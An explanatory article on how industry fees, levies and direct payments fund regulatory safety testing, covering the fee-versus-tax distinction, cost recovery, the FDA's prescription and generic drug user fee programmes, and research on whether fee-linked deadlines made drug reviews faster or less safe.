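# Industry fees for funding regulatory safety testing and inspection

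## What is a regulatory fee, and who else can pay for safety testing?

A regulatory fee is a payment that a public body requires from a firm or person in connection with regulating them. Governments use such fees to help pay for reviewing new medicines, licensing nuclear plants, supervising banks and certifying engines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Federal User Fees* (2015) that some individual fees brought in more than $1 billion a year. The usual reason for charging the firm instead of the taxpayer is that the firm benefits from the work or makes it necessary, though people often worry that a regulator will be lenient with those who fund it. These arguments now also apply to artificial intelligence, where lawmakers and researchers disagree over whether the companies that build the most capable models should pay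 for outsiders to test them.

American agencies collect "fees", "assessments" and "contributions" that can work in much the same way, and GAO found no standard definition of a regulatory user fee. The payments are easier to sort by how the money gets from the payer to the tester than by name.

### Four ways to pay an inspector

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency out of general taxation. When a police officer stops a lorry to check its brakes, an appropriation funds the check and the haulier pays nothing.

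A user fee is a charge to a specific payer for a specific service, such as the fee a learner driver pays to take the driving test.

A levy is a recurring compulsory charge on every firm in a regulated group. It funds oversight in general, so a firm owes it even for a year in which it wasn't inspected. Federal credit unions in the United States, for example, pay an annual levy to their regulator, which bases each credit union's share partly on its assets. Assets are the fee base in this case, meaning the quantity from which the regulator calculates the charge.

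Lastly, the firm can pay the tester directly. This is the auditee-pays model, called issuer-pays in the credit-rating business. For example, the owner of an older car in Great Britain chooses a private garage to carry out the yearly roadworthiness test and pays the garage for it. Delegation is a closely related model in which a regulator authorises a firm's own employees to carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. An electrician in England who belongs to an approved scheme can certify that his own wiring meets the building regulations, and engineers at American aircraft makers do something similar for the aviation regulator.

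In practice, agencies combine these funding sources. Drug companies' fees cover part of the cost of reviewing their applications, and general revenue covers the rest. According to GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015), the reasoning is that the public benefits too.

### Where a fee ends and a tax begins

The difference between a fee and a tax matters because legislatures are reluctant to share the power to tax. A court may strike down an agency's fee if it is too much like a tax.

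In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider an annual fee on cable television operators. Since 1964 the FCC had charged modest filing fees that brought in about a quarter of its appropriation, and committees in Congress wanted the industry to cover the full amount. The FCC estimated that it spent $1,145,400 on regulating cable and set a fee of 30 cents per subscriber to raise almost exactly that sum. The Court reasoned that a fee goes with a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence, and gives the payer a benefit that the rest of society does not share. A 1952 statute had given agencies a general power to charge fees, but not to tax. Some of the money spent on supervising cable must also have benefited the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure", so the FCC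 could not simply charge the operators its full costs. In a companion case about power companies, the Court added that a fee presupposes an application or a specific service to an identifiable recipient. On that reading, an agency cannot use the 1952 statute to charge companies merely for belonging to an industry it regulates.

Those rulings limit what agencies may do under one general statute. Congress can give a particular agency much broader authority, and often has. The clearest recent precedent is *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a levy on telephone carriers that subsidises service for rural and poor customers. The FCC sets the rate each quarter by dividing the programme's projected expenses by the carriers' total projected revenue, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own revenue. The rate was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022.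 The challengers argued that the levy was a tax, and that Congress therefore had to fix a rate or a cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress had described the programme in some detail and told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for it, which the majority read as barring the FCC from collecting either more or less than the programme needed.

Justice Kagan's majority opinion also called the distinction between fees and taxes "a morass". For example, banks pay assessments to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. These could be fees, because a bank must pay them to keep its charter, or taxes, because supervision protects everyone. The challengers' lawyer could not say which they were.

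Under the 2025 decision, a legislature can tell an agency to recover the cost of defined work without naming a figure, but the law does have to mention money. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a presidential power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs, and observed that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. A safety agency with a broad mandate but no funding clause would probably have to rely on appropriations and narrow service fees.

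Other countries distinguish fees from taxes differently. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?*, every levy in Australia is legally a tax and needs a tax Act. The government can still record a levy as non-tax revenue in its accounts, provided the levy raises no more than the regulation costs.

The British statistics office, ONS (2019), decides whether a charge counts as a fee by looking at what the payer gets. It asks whether the public body does real work in return and charges in proportion to that work, whether the body plans a surplus to spend on something unrelated, and whether the benefit goes to the payer or to a wider group. A compulsory charge can count as a fee, and a reasonable charge for checking the safety of business premises does. Visa charges do not, because the Home Office sets them above cost and spends the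 surplus on such things as stopping drug smuggling. The charge for registering land does not either, because it depends on the property's value. The owner of a £100,000 city flat pays the same as the owner of £100,000 worth of farmland, although the farmland takes far more mapping. A levy that rises with a company's revenue would have the same problem, because it would depend on the payer's size rather than the work the payer causes.

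### Full and partial cost recovery

Cost recovery is a rule that an agency's fees must add up to all of its costs, or to a set share of them. Full recovery includes costs beyond inspectors' wages, such as the overheads, depreciation and cost of capital that the Northern Ireland Department of Finance (2023) counts. Australia allows its agencies to recover only "efficient" costs, the least they could spend and still do the job, which gives payers some protection against being charged for needlessly expensive work.

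When fees cover only part of a regulator's costs, taxpayers pay the rest. A government may choose this split because it judges that the public benefits, because it wants to spare small firms, or because the fee pays for something extra, such as a faster review than the appropriation alone would fund.

Fees meant to recover all of a service's costs can fall short. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) examined seven fee-charging services of the British government. Those that aimed to recover all their costs recovered 88% on average in 2023–24, and six of them fell a combined £340 million short. Departments took 63 weeks on average to change a fee. The Public Accounts Committee's *Treasury's approach to charging for public services has unfair impact on taxpayers* (2025) found that passport and family court fees had missed their targets by more than 10%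 for five years running. HM Treasury now tells departments to balance costs and charges over a defined period, so a surplus in one year can offset a shortfall in another. But if the cost of testing a product doubles within a few months and the fee takes over a year to change, either taxpayers will have to cover the difference or the quality of testing will suffer. GAO notes that for American agencies that rely on fees, the amount they collect can determine how often and how quickly they regulate, and a drop in collections does not bring a matching drop in their costs.

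### Four questions to ask of any scheme

To judge how much pressure the person doing the test is under, it helps to know who sets the charge, who collects it, who chooses the tester, and who can cut off the money. Knowing whether the charge is a fee or a levy reveals little about that pressure.

Congress can set the amount of a fee or let the agency set it. In 2015, GAO found that Congress had written into law the fee for each pesticide application, as well as the total that tobacco companies owed each year and a formula for dividing it among them. The OCC decided for itself how much to collect from banks.

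A regulator does not have to collect a fee itself. A private non-profit company runs the telephone levy from day to day, and the Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes the final decision on the rate.

The power to cut off the money is the easiest to overlook. In the United States, an agency needs one legal authority to charge a fee and another to spend the proceeds. The Environmental Protection Agency charged engine makers for certification, but Congress never released the money, so the agency ran the programme on appropriations. By the end of fiscal year 2014, the fund held $370 million that the agency could not spend. Payers can sometimes cut off money too. An American bank can leave its regulator, the OCC, by swapping its national charter for a state one, and OCC officials told GAO that they keep a reserve partly to protect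 against such departures.

Anna, a hypothetical inspector, tests fairground rides. Testing a big wheel takes her a week and costs $10,000. Ride owners always bear this cost, but the money can reach her in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who collects it | Who chooses Anna | Who can cut off the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner hires her | Anna and the owner, by bargaining | Anna | The owner | The owner |
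| A fee for each test | The state agency | The agency | The agency | The owner, by moving the ride to another state |
| A levy paid straight into a pooled fund | The legislature, in statute | The fund | The fund | The legislature, by changing the law |
| A levy that the legislature releases each year | The legislature | The agency | The agency | The legislature, by doing nothing |

Suppose the owner hires Anna. If he is happy with her, he will keep her for another four years at $10,000 a year. If she fails the wheel, there is an even chance that he will hire someone else, so failing it costs her $20,000 in expected income. Passing it costs her nothing unless the wheel later breaks. Her reputation and the threat of a lawsuit give her reasons to fail an unsafe wheel, and for some inspectors they may be enough, but accidents are rare and she could lose the contract next spring.

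If the agency collects the $10,000 and pays Anna a salary, she loses nothing by failing the wheel, but the agency might. Say the state has 100 rides, each tested once a year, and one company owns 30 of them, so it supplies $300,000 of the agency's $1 million budget. If the company can register its rides in a neighboring state instead, failing one of its wheels puts that money at risk. Anna's manager knows this even if Anna never thinks about it. The agency also sets the price, so it has some reason to require more testing than a wheel needs.

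A pooled fund removes most of this problem because it collects from all the regulated firms and pays inspectors whom the firms did not choose. The company owes its share as long as it runs rides in the state, and it cannot pick a more lenient inspector. It can still complain to legislators. If they must release the money every year, complaints can influence each year's decision, and Anna's job may depend on a budget vote unrelated to big wheels.

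### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge on behalf of others has a private interest that could sway the judgement. If the owner hires Anna, she has a conflict from the day she signs the contract, before she inspects the wheel, and she still has it even if she fails the wheel.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Because capture describes how an agency behaves, a funding arrangement alone cannot establish it. Someone who alleges capture has to show that the agency's decisions favoured the industry over the public interest. An agency funded entirely by taxes can also be captured, since it may still rely on industry for information or hire staff who hope to work there later.

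An individual's financial stake and an agency's dependence on a payer need different remedies. If Anna owned shares in the fairground, her employer could make her sell them or have a colleague inspect the wheel. But if an agency gets a third of its income from one company, reassigning the case to another official doesn't remove the conflict, because the institution as a whole has a reason to keep the company happy even if none of its officials has a personal stake.

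An agency can try to keep fees from influencing its decisions. Officials told GAO that they assign payments and regulatory reviews to separate staff, and that they open fee-setting to public interest groups as well as to the firms that pay. They described these steps largely as ways to avoid the appearance of capture, and GAO did not measure whether any of them changed a decision.

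## How do drug makers pay for the review of their products?

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new prescription drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company designs, runs and normally pays for the clinical trials, and late-stage trials can cost tens of millions of dollars. The FDA does not repeat the trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), FDA staff assess the medical, chemical, statistical and pharmacological evidence separately and then decide whether to approve the drug. Since the early 1990s, the company has also paid a fee towards that review.

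The fee pays FDA reviewers to judge evidence that the company produced. The FDA can also spend some of the money on monitoring trials and inspecting factories before approval, so reviewers don't have to rely entirely on the company's word. Makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, need much less evidence. They can rely on the FDA's earlier findings about the original drug, but must show that their copy has the same active ingredient and is bioequivalent, meaning roughly that the body absorbs it in the same way.

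### The bargain of 1992

Congress used to pay for drug reviews out of general taxation, and companies often waited years for an answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives an average review time of more than 29 months for 1992, and current medians of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber, a business federation that wants Congress to renew the industry fees, credits them with the whole improvement. Figures from two dates can't establish that the fees caused it, and comparing an average with medians can be misleading because a few very slow reviews can raise an average without affecting a median.

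Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, or PDUFA, in 1992. Companies would pay fees, and in exchange the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. At first, the FDA could spend the fees only on work done between receiving an application and deciding on it. Congress later let the agency spend them on other work, such as advising companies during early development and tracking side effects after approval.

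Fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in fiscal year 1993. By fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

### From a revenue target to a bill

Companies pay an application fee when they submit a drug for review, and a program fee every year for each approved product. The application fee is half as much if the application doesn't need clinical data. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays for at most five products under any one approved application.

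The FDA works backwards from a total. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains the full arithmetic for the year that began in October 2025:

| Component of the target | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313% | $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and retaining specialists | $4,000,000 |
| Extra review workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed with industry | $4,864,860 |
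| Topping up the reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs | $40,627,674 |
| **Target, rounded** | **$1,556,038,000** |

The inflation rate is a weighted average of two others. The FDA's cost per employee had risen by an average of 5.4494% a year, and the FDA applied that rate to the 62.9725% of the programme's costs that went on staff. It applied the rise in consumer prices around Washington, 4.3202% a year, to the remaining 37.0275%.

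By law, application fees must supply 20% of the target and program fees 80%. The FDA expected the equivalent of 66.469 full-fee applications, the average for the previous ten years, counting each half-fee application as half. It divided the 20% share, $311,207,600, by that number to get an application fee of $4,682,003. It divided the 80% share, $1,244,830,400, by the 2,815 products it expected companies to pay for and got a program fee of $442,213.

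The current rates, for fiscal year 2027, are a little lower. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and a program fee of $416,857 for each product. A company that applies this winter to sell a new blood-pressure pill, and submits trial data, would pay $4,600,753 straight away. If the FDA approves the pill in three strengths, the company would owe three program fees a year, or $1,250,571 at the 2027 rate. With eight strengths, it would owe only five fees a year, or $2,084,285.

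The rates fell even though the base rose. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, gives a 2027 base of $1,515,410,160, almost 6% more than the year before. The new base equals the 2026 target before the last two items in the table, so most of one year's increases carry over into the next. Individual fees can still drop if the FDA expects to divide the total among more payers. They can also drop if the FDA holds more than 14 weeks of reserves, because the law then requires it to collect less.

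Program fees make the agency's income steadier. Until 2017, application fees had to supply a third of fee revenue, and the rest came from annual fees on products and factories. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA expected about 70 full-fee applications and received about 53, which left application fee revenue 25% below the estimate. One likely reason is that the FDA forgot to subtract refunds when it counted past applications, so it expected too many payers and set the fee too low. But program fee revenue was 6% above the estimate, so total fee revenue was only 0.12% short.

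These rules also affect what the FDA can gain from each decision. It collects the application fee before it reviews the drug, and a company whose application is rejected can normally resubmit without paying again. Approving a drug adds a payer, but the annual fee target stays the same, so the main effect is to divide the total among more payers. A drug company also can't choose a more lenient reviewer, the way the owner of a fairground ride could if he hired the inspector himself. If fees do put pressure on the FDA, it is more likely to come from companies acting together than from any one applicant.

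### Who does not pay

A small business pays nothing for its first application. The FDA can also waive or reduce a fee to protect public health or when the fee would significantly hinder innovation. Applications for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, are usually exempt.

Fee exceptions are common. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received the equivalent of 68 full applications with a fee and 51.25 without one, so about 43% were free. Orphan drugs accounted for 39.25 of the free applications and small businesses for 10. Because the revenue target is fixed, the remaining applicants pay higher fees to make up the difference.

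A company gets back 75% of its fee if the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, or if the company withdraws it before that point.

### The floor under taxpayers' money

A legislature may be tempted to stop funding an agency that can charge industry fees. Congress meant the drug fees to supplement appropriations, not replace them (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The FDA can collect and spend the fees only in years that meet three conditions.

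One condition is that the whole agency's appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as large as in fiscal year 1997, after adjusting for inflation. In 2025 this minimum was $1.59 billion, and the appropriation was $3.52 billion.

Congress must also specify the amount of fees in each year's appropriation act. For 2025 it specified $1,422,104,000. Before 2010 the FDA sometimes collected more than the specified amount, and it still holds about $79 million that it can't spend. Congress has since changed the wording so that the agency can use any excess it collects.

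Finally, the FDA must spend at least as much taxpayer money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. The minimum for 2025 was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. If it had spent $112 million less, it would have lost the right to more than $1.4 billion in fees, so a fairly small cut could have shut down most of the programme.

The floor on taxpayer funding rises with inflation but not with the amount of work, so it has not kept the taxpayers' share from shrinking. At 2025 spending levels, fees could have covered about 84% of the programme without taxpayer funding falling below the floor.

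### Renewal every five years

The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate a written agreement, called the commitment letter, that sets performance goals. The best-known goal is to approve or reject 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six months. Acceptance takes about two months, which explains why the Chamber's medians are 12 and 8 months.

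The goals let companies influence how the agency works without giving them a say in decisions about any particular drug. Companies can ask for more meetings, earlier feedback or more staff in a neglected area, and the FDA can ask for the money to provide them. Congress then has to pass a law. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged in every previous renewal. Members often treat the bill as one they must pass, because so much of the FDA's budget depends on it, and they add other changes to drug law to it.

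Patients and consumers have a weaker position than drug makers. The FDA holds public meetings, invites comments and meets separately with advocacy groups, but it negotiates the agreement with industry. After the latest talks ended, advocacy groups asked the FDA whether it would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. Officials said they would consider it.

The FDA's current authority to charge drug makers these fees ends on 30 September 2027. Talks on the next five years began with a public meeting in July 2025, where the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested lowering the fees, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. *PDUFA VIII*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reported from the minutes that the technical discussions had finished by May 2026. The FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August, held a public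 meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October, according to the timetable in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

The draft would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion. It would also add two meetings about factories, one a few months before a company applies and one after an inspection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports these meetings because manufacturing problems are a leading reason for the FDA to turn down an application, even when the trial results are strong.

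The health secretary must still send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress must pass a law before the current one expires. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the draft could still change. In November a senior FDA official said that the midterm elections would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

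### Generic drugs and factory inspections

Makers of generic drugs paid no such fees until 2012. By then they were submitting more applications and using more foreign factories than the FDA could keep up with. Congress created a separate set of fees for them, and the FDA promised to work through the backlog. By September 2017 it had acted on 98% of the old applications.

Part of the money comes from an annual fee on each factory. The fee is $15,000 higher for a foreign factory because inspecting abroad costs more. The table combines the 2027 rates from RAPS with the factory counts from Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fees Announced for FY 2027* (2026). GDUFA stands for the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments.

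| What the plant makes | US plants | Fee for each | Foreign plants | Fee for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredients | 81 | $39,680 | 672 | $54,680 |
| Finished drugs | 156 | $230,033 | 332 | $245,033 |
| Finished drugs, under contract for other firms | 92 | $55,208 | 155 | $70,208 |

Multiplying the fees by the number of plants gives about $173 million a year, roughly a quarter of the generic programme's base revenue. About 78% of the plants are outside the United States, so most of this money comes from the plants hardest for the FDA to reach.

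The owner of a generic-drug factory pays the FDA a fee every year, whether or not an inspector comes, which makes the charge a levy despite its official name. The FDA can spend generic-drug fees on inspections, but also on reviewing applications, safety monitoring and research. The owner has no say in who inspects the plant. If the FDA forces a bad factory to close, the owners of the remaining factories cover its share when the agency next sets the rates.

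### How much of each regulator's budget comes from fees

Fees supply just over half of the FDA's budget, but the share differs greatly between programmes. The table uses the amounts Congress approved for fiscal year 2026, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

| FDA programme | Total, $ million | From fees, $ million | Fee share |
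|---|---|---|---|
| Human foods | 1,185 | 13 | 1% |
| Animal drugs and foods | 279 | 61 | 22% |
| Medical devices and radiation | 914 | 459 | 50% |
| Biologics, such as vaccines | 601 | 342 | 57% |
| Human drugs | 2,498 | 1,813 | 73% |
| Tobacco | 688 | 688 | 100% |
| Whole agency, including overheads | 7,069 | 3,641 | 52% |

The agency's dependence on fees is growing. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, fee revenue rose by 32% and taxpayer funding by 4%, before adjusting for inflation. The administration has asked for another cut in appropriations for 2027, which would bring the fee share to about 54%.

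European regulators rely on fees even more than the FDA does. In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, that industry fees supplied 89% of the budget of the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, and 86% of the budget of Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Neither agency regulates food or tobacco, so the FDA's human drugs programme, at 73%, is a fairer comparison than the FDA as a whole.

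### The 2025 shutdown and job cuts

The US government partly shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed appropriations for the new fiscal year. The FDA still depended on Congress despite its fee funding. It could not collect the new year's fees without an appropriation act specifying the amount, so it stopped accepting new drug applications that required a fee.

During the shutdown, the FDA could keep reviewing the applications it already had by using fees left over from earlier years. It had $335 million of these fees available at the end of September, enough for about eleven and a half weeks of normal work, and the shutdown lasted about six weeks. The food programme, which gets almost nothing from fees, had very little of this protection.

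A smaller fee programme, for over-the-counter drugs, had no legal authority during the shutdown. Its authority expired at the end of September, and Congress renewed it in the law that reopened the government. The prescription-drug programme will also lose its authority in October 2027 unless Congress renews it in time.

Fees gave less protection against deliberate job cuts. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency but spare reviewers and inspectors. The staffing figures for that year are hard to interpret. Work on prescription drugs rose from 5,001 to 5,153 staff-years overall, but fell from 3,528 to 3,487 at the main drug centre and from 169 to 139 at the inspections office. Headquarters grew from 288 to 411, so some of the change may reflect transfers. The FDA also counts approved leave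 as time worked, so employees at home awaiting dismissal could still appear in the total.

The accounts show that a lack of fee money did not limit hiring. By the end of September 2025, the FDA's drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts meant to handle extra workload. The FDA spent about 8% less in fees that year than its revenue target, and its unspent balance grew by $117 million to $414 million. The FDA may spend prescription-drug fees only on drug review, so the government could not move that money to another programme. But the companies that had paid the fees could not make the agency fill the posts.

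## Did industry fees make drug regulators faster, or more lenient?

The FDA reviews new drugs much faster than it did before companies began paying fees in 1992. Critics argue that it has also become more lenient. When they blame "the fees," they may mean the extra staff the fees paid for, the deadlines that came with the money, or the agency's loyalty to the companies that pay.

Suppose an FDA reviewer is assessing a new heart drug. If fees pay for a second statistician, her team can do the same checks in less time, and patients should be no worse off. If the deadline is Friday, she may settle the warning label in an afternoon instead of a week. If her managers want to please the industry that funds them, they may accept a weaker trial, even when the deadline is months away.

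More staff should shorten reviews without making the approved drugs more dangerous. Deadline pressure should cause a cluster of approvals just before the due date, with more safety problems among those drugs. Loyalty to the companies that pay the fees should lower the standard all year round, so that the FDA approves some drugs it would once have rejected. Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines together, so comparing drugs from before and after 1992 can't separate these effects.

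### How much of the speed came from fees

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, measured the time from application to approval for 662 drugs.

| Period | Mean, months | Median, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First fee law, 1992–97 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Second fee law, 1997–2002 | 16.1 | 12.3 |

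Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the fees. Berndt and colleagues estimated that if this trend had continued, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002, after adjusting for factors such as disease type and priority status. The actual figure in 2002 was 14.2 months. By that estimate, the fee laws account for 6.2 of the 10 months saved, or roughly two-thirds, and most of the gain came in the first five years. If so, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is wrong to credit fees with the whole improvement.

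Even two-thirds may be too high, because the FDA was under other pressure to speed up. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* describes how AIDS activists and other groups pushed for quicker access to medicines during the 1980s. The FDA put AIDS drugs on a fast track, and in 1988 it set up a quicker route for drugs against life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it began to approve some drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as slower tumour growth that is likely to predict a real benefit. Adjusting for the type of disease would remove some of this effect from the estimate, but probably not all.

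Extra staff seem to explain much of the improvement. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the same speed with tax funding. The deadlines may also explain some of the improvement, because the agency was hiring quickly in the same years that it had to meet them.

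Mark Fendrick, the study's senior author, told HealthDay (2003) that there was no evidence of preferential treatment. But the study measured how long reviews took, not how good the decisions were, and an agency could approve weak drugs at the speed its staffing predicts.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter next studied safety, with the physician Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan James Zucker. According to Harvard Magazine, they used data on the new molecular entities (roughly, drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials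 replied in the same journal, disputing whether the result was robust.

Carpenter returned to the question with three new co-authors and a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first asked whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it hadn't already done so.

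Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the fee law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

The evidence from standard drugs is even stronger. The first fee law gave the FDA 12 months to review them, and approvals surged in month 12. After the deadline changed to 10 months in 1997, the surge moved to month 10. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

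The evidence on safety is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, comparing those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts.

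Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal figure is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. For black-box warnings, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.7. Correcting a handful of records could therefore change the result considerably. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety*, a direct reply to the 2012 paper, reports that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After fixing both, Schick and colleagues found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the FDA officials' 2008 reply, with a third colleague.

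Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who had no part in this dispute, studied the drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They reported in 2017 that about a third later had a safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act, and that such problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline. Their result makes it less likely that the original finding was just a product of bad data. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, still describes the connection as potential.

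Comparing drugs by how close to a deadline they were approved is a good way to isolate deadline pressure. The FDA reviewed all 337 drugs in the 2012 comparison after the fees began, so industry money can't by itself explain a difference between a drug approved in month 10 and one approved in month 13. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether the FDA favored the companies that paid it, since equal leniency in every month would affect both groups alike.

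The comparison also has a weakness that cleaning the data can't fix, because the FDA doesn't assign approval dates at random. Reviews of the most troublesome drugs may tend to run right up to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching drugs that were similar in other ways, but they could match only on characteristics they could observe.

### How a deadline could make a drug less safe

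A hurried review could do harm by producing a poor label, even for a drug that is safe at one dose or for most patients. Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA decides on the dose, who should not take it and what the label must warn about, and it usually settles the label last. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, and the inspectors warned of a rush to finish labels.

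Deadlines may also lead the FDA to seek less outside advice. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency was less likely to consult an advisory committee of outside experts about drugs it reviewed under deadlines than about earlier drugs. Among the drugs reviewed under deadlines, it also seemed to consult committees less often about those it approved just before the due date, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

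The deadlines put pressure on the FDA partly because money is at stake. Carpenter and colleagues argue that if the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. A missed deadline is also obvious at once, while the harm from a careless label may take years to emerge and is hard to trace to the review. Deadline pressure and industry funding are connected, but Congress could change one without the other, either by keeping the fees and allowing more time or by funding the FDA entirely from taxes and keeping the deadlines.

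Regulators also rush when no fee is at stake. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia.

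These dates have no special role in the fee system. The FDA's financial year ends in September, and its review deadlines run from the date of each application. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a new month, a new year or a holiday. December surges were larger in years when a regulator had approved relatively few drugs before December.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs, although the American result alone was only borderline significant. The researchers found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get a hasty year-end review. If they are right that regulators rush to clear their desks before the year ends, ending industry funding would leave part of the problem in place.

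### Review speed and side effects

Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, asked whether faster reviews led to more harm, regardless of when the deadline fell. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA for drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. The 310 drugs had 96,751 such reports in their first two years on the market, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, published by AHRQ, a federal health research agency that helped fund the work.

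A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reports of deaths. The average drug in the sample had about 312 serious reports, so 12% would be roughly 37 more. Olson controlled for factors including how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was and how long it had already been sold abroad.

With review speed held constant, going through the fee programme made little difference to how many adverse reactions a drug caused. This counts against the idea that the FDA came to favour the companies that paid it. If industry money had lowered the safety standard across the board, drugs reviewed under the fee programme should have caused more adverse reactions than earlier drugs with equally long reviews.

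Unlike Olson, Grabowski and Wang found no significant link between review length and serious reactions in their main analysis, which covered 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. In one alternative version, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year, but they suspected a few unusual drugs had produced that result. They agreed with Olson about the fees themselves. Whether a company had applied before or after the fee law made no significant difference in any version they tried.

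It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about speed. Olson's sample goes back two years further, so it probably includes more of the very slow reviews from before the fees. Grabowski and Wang included biological products, which Olson's sample of chemical drugs left out, and they measured drug use from sales, while Olson used a survey of patients. Both studies also depend on voluntary reports of adverse reactions. Doctors fail to report many reactions, and a report shows only that someone suspected the drug was the cause.

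In Grabowski and Wang's framework, a shorter review probably means more risk for a given number of staff, and adding staff lowers the risk at every review length. The fee law both shortened reviews and added staff, so in theory it could have made drugs either safer or more dangerous. The net effect could be close to zero even if deadlines do some harm.

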